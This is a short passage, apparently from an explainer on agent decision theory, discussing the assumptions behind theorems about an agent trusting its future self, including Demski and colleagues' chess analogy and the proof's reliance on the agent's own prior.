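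That trust is a strong assumption. The agent must value "whatever my later self finds best" at least as highly as it would value the best response if it already knew what that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also requires an agent that can reason accurately about its own expectations, and there is no version yet for agents that are uncertain about the results of calculations. Every expected value in these theorems comes from the agent's own prior, so an agent with a foolish prior would also see no reason to change itself.
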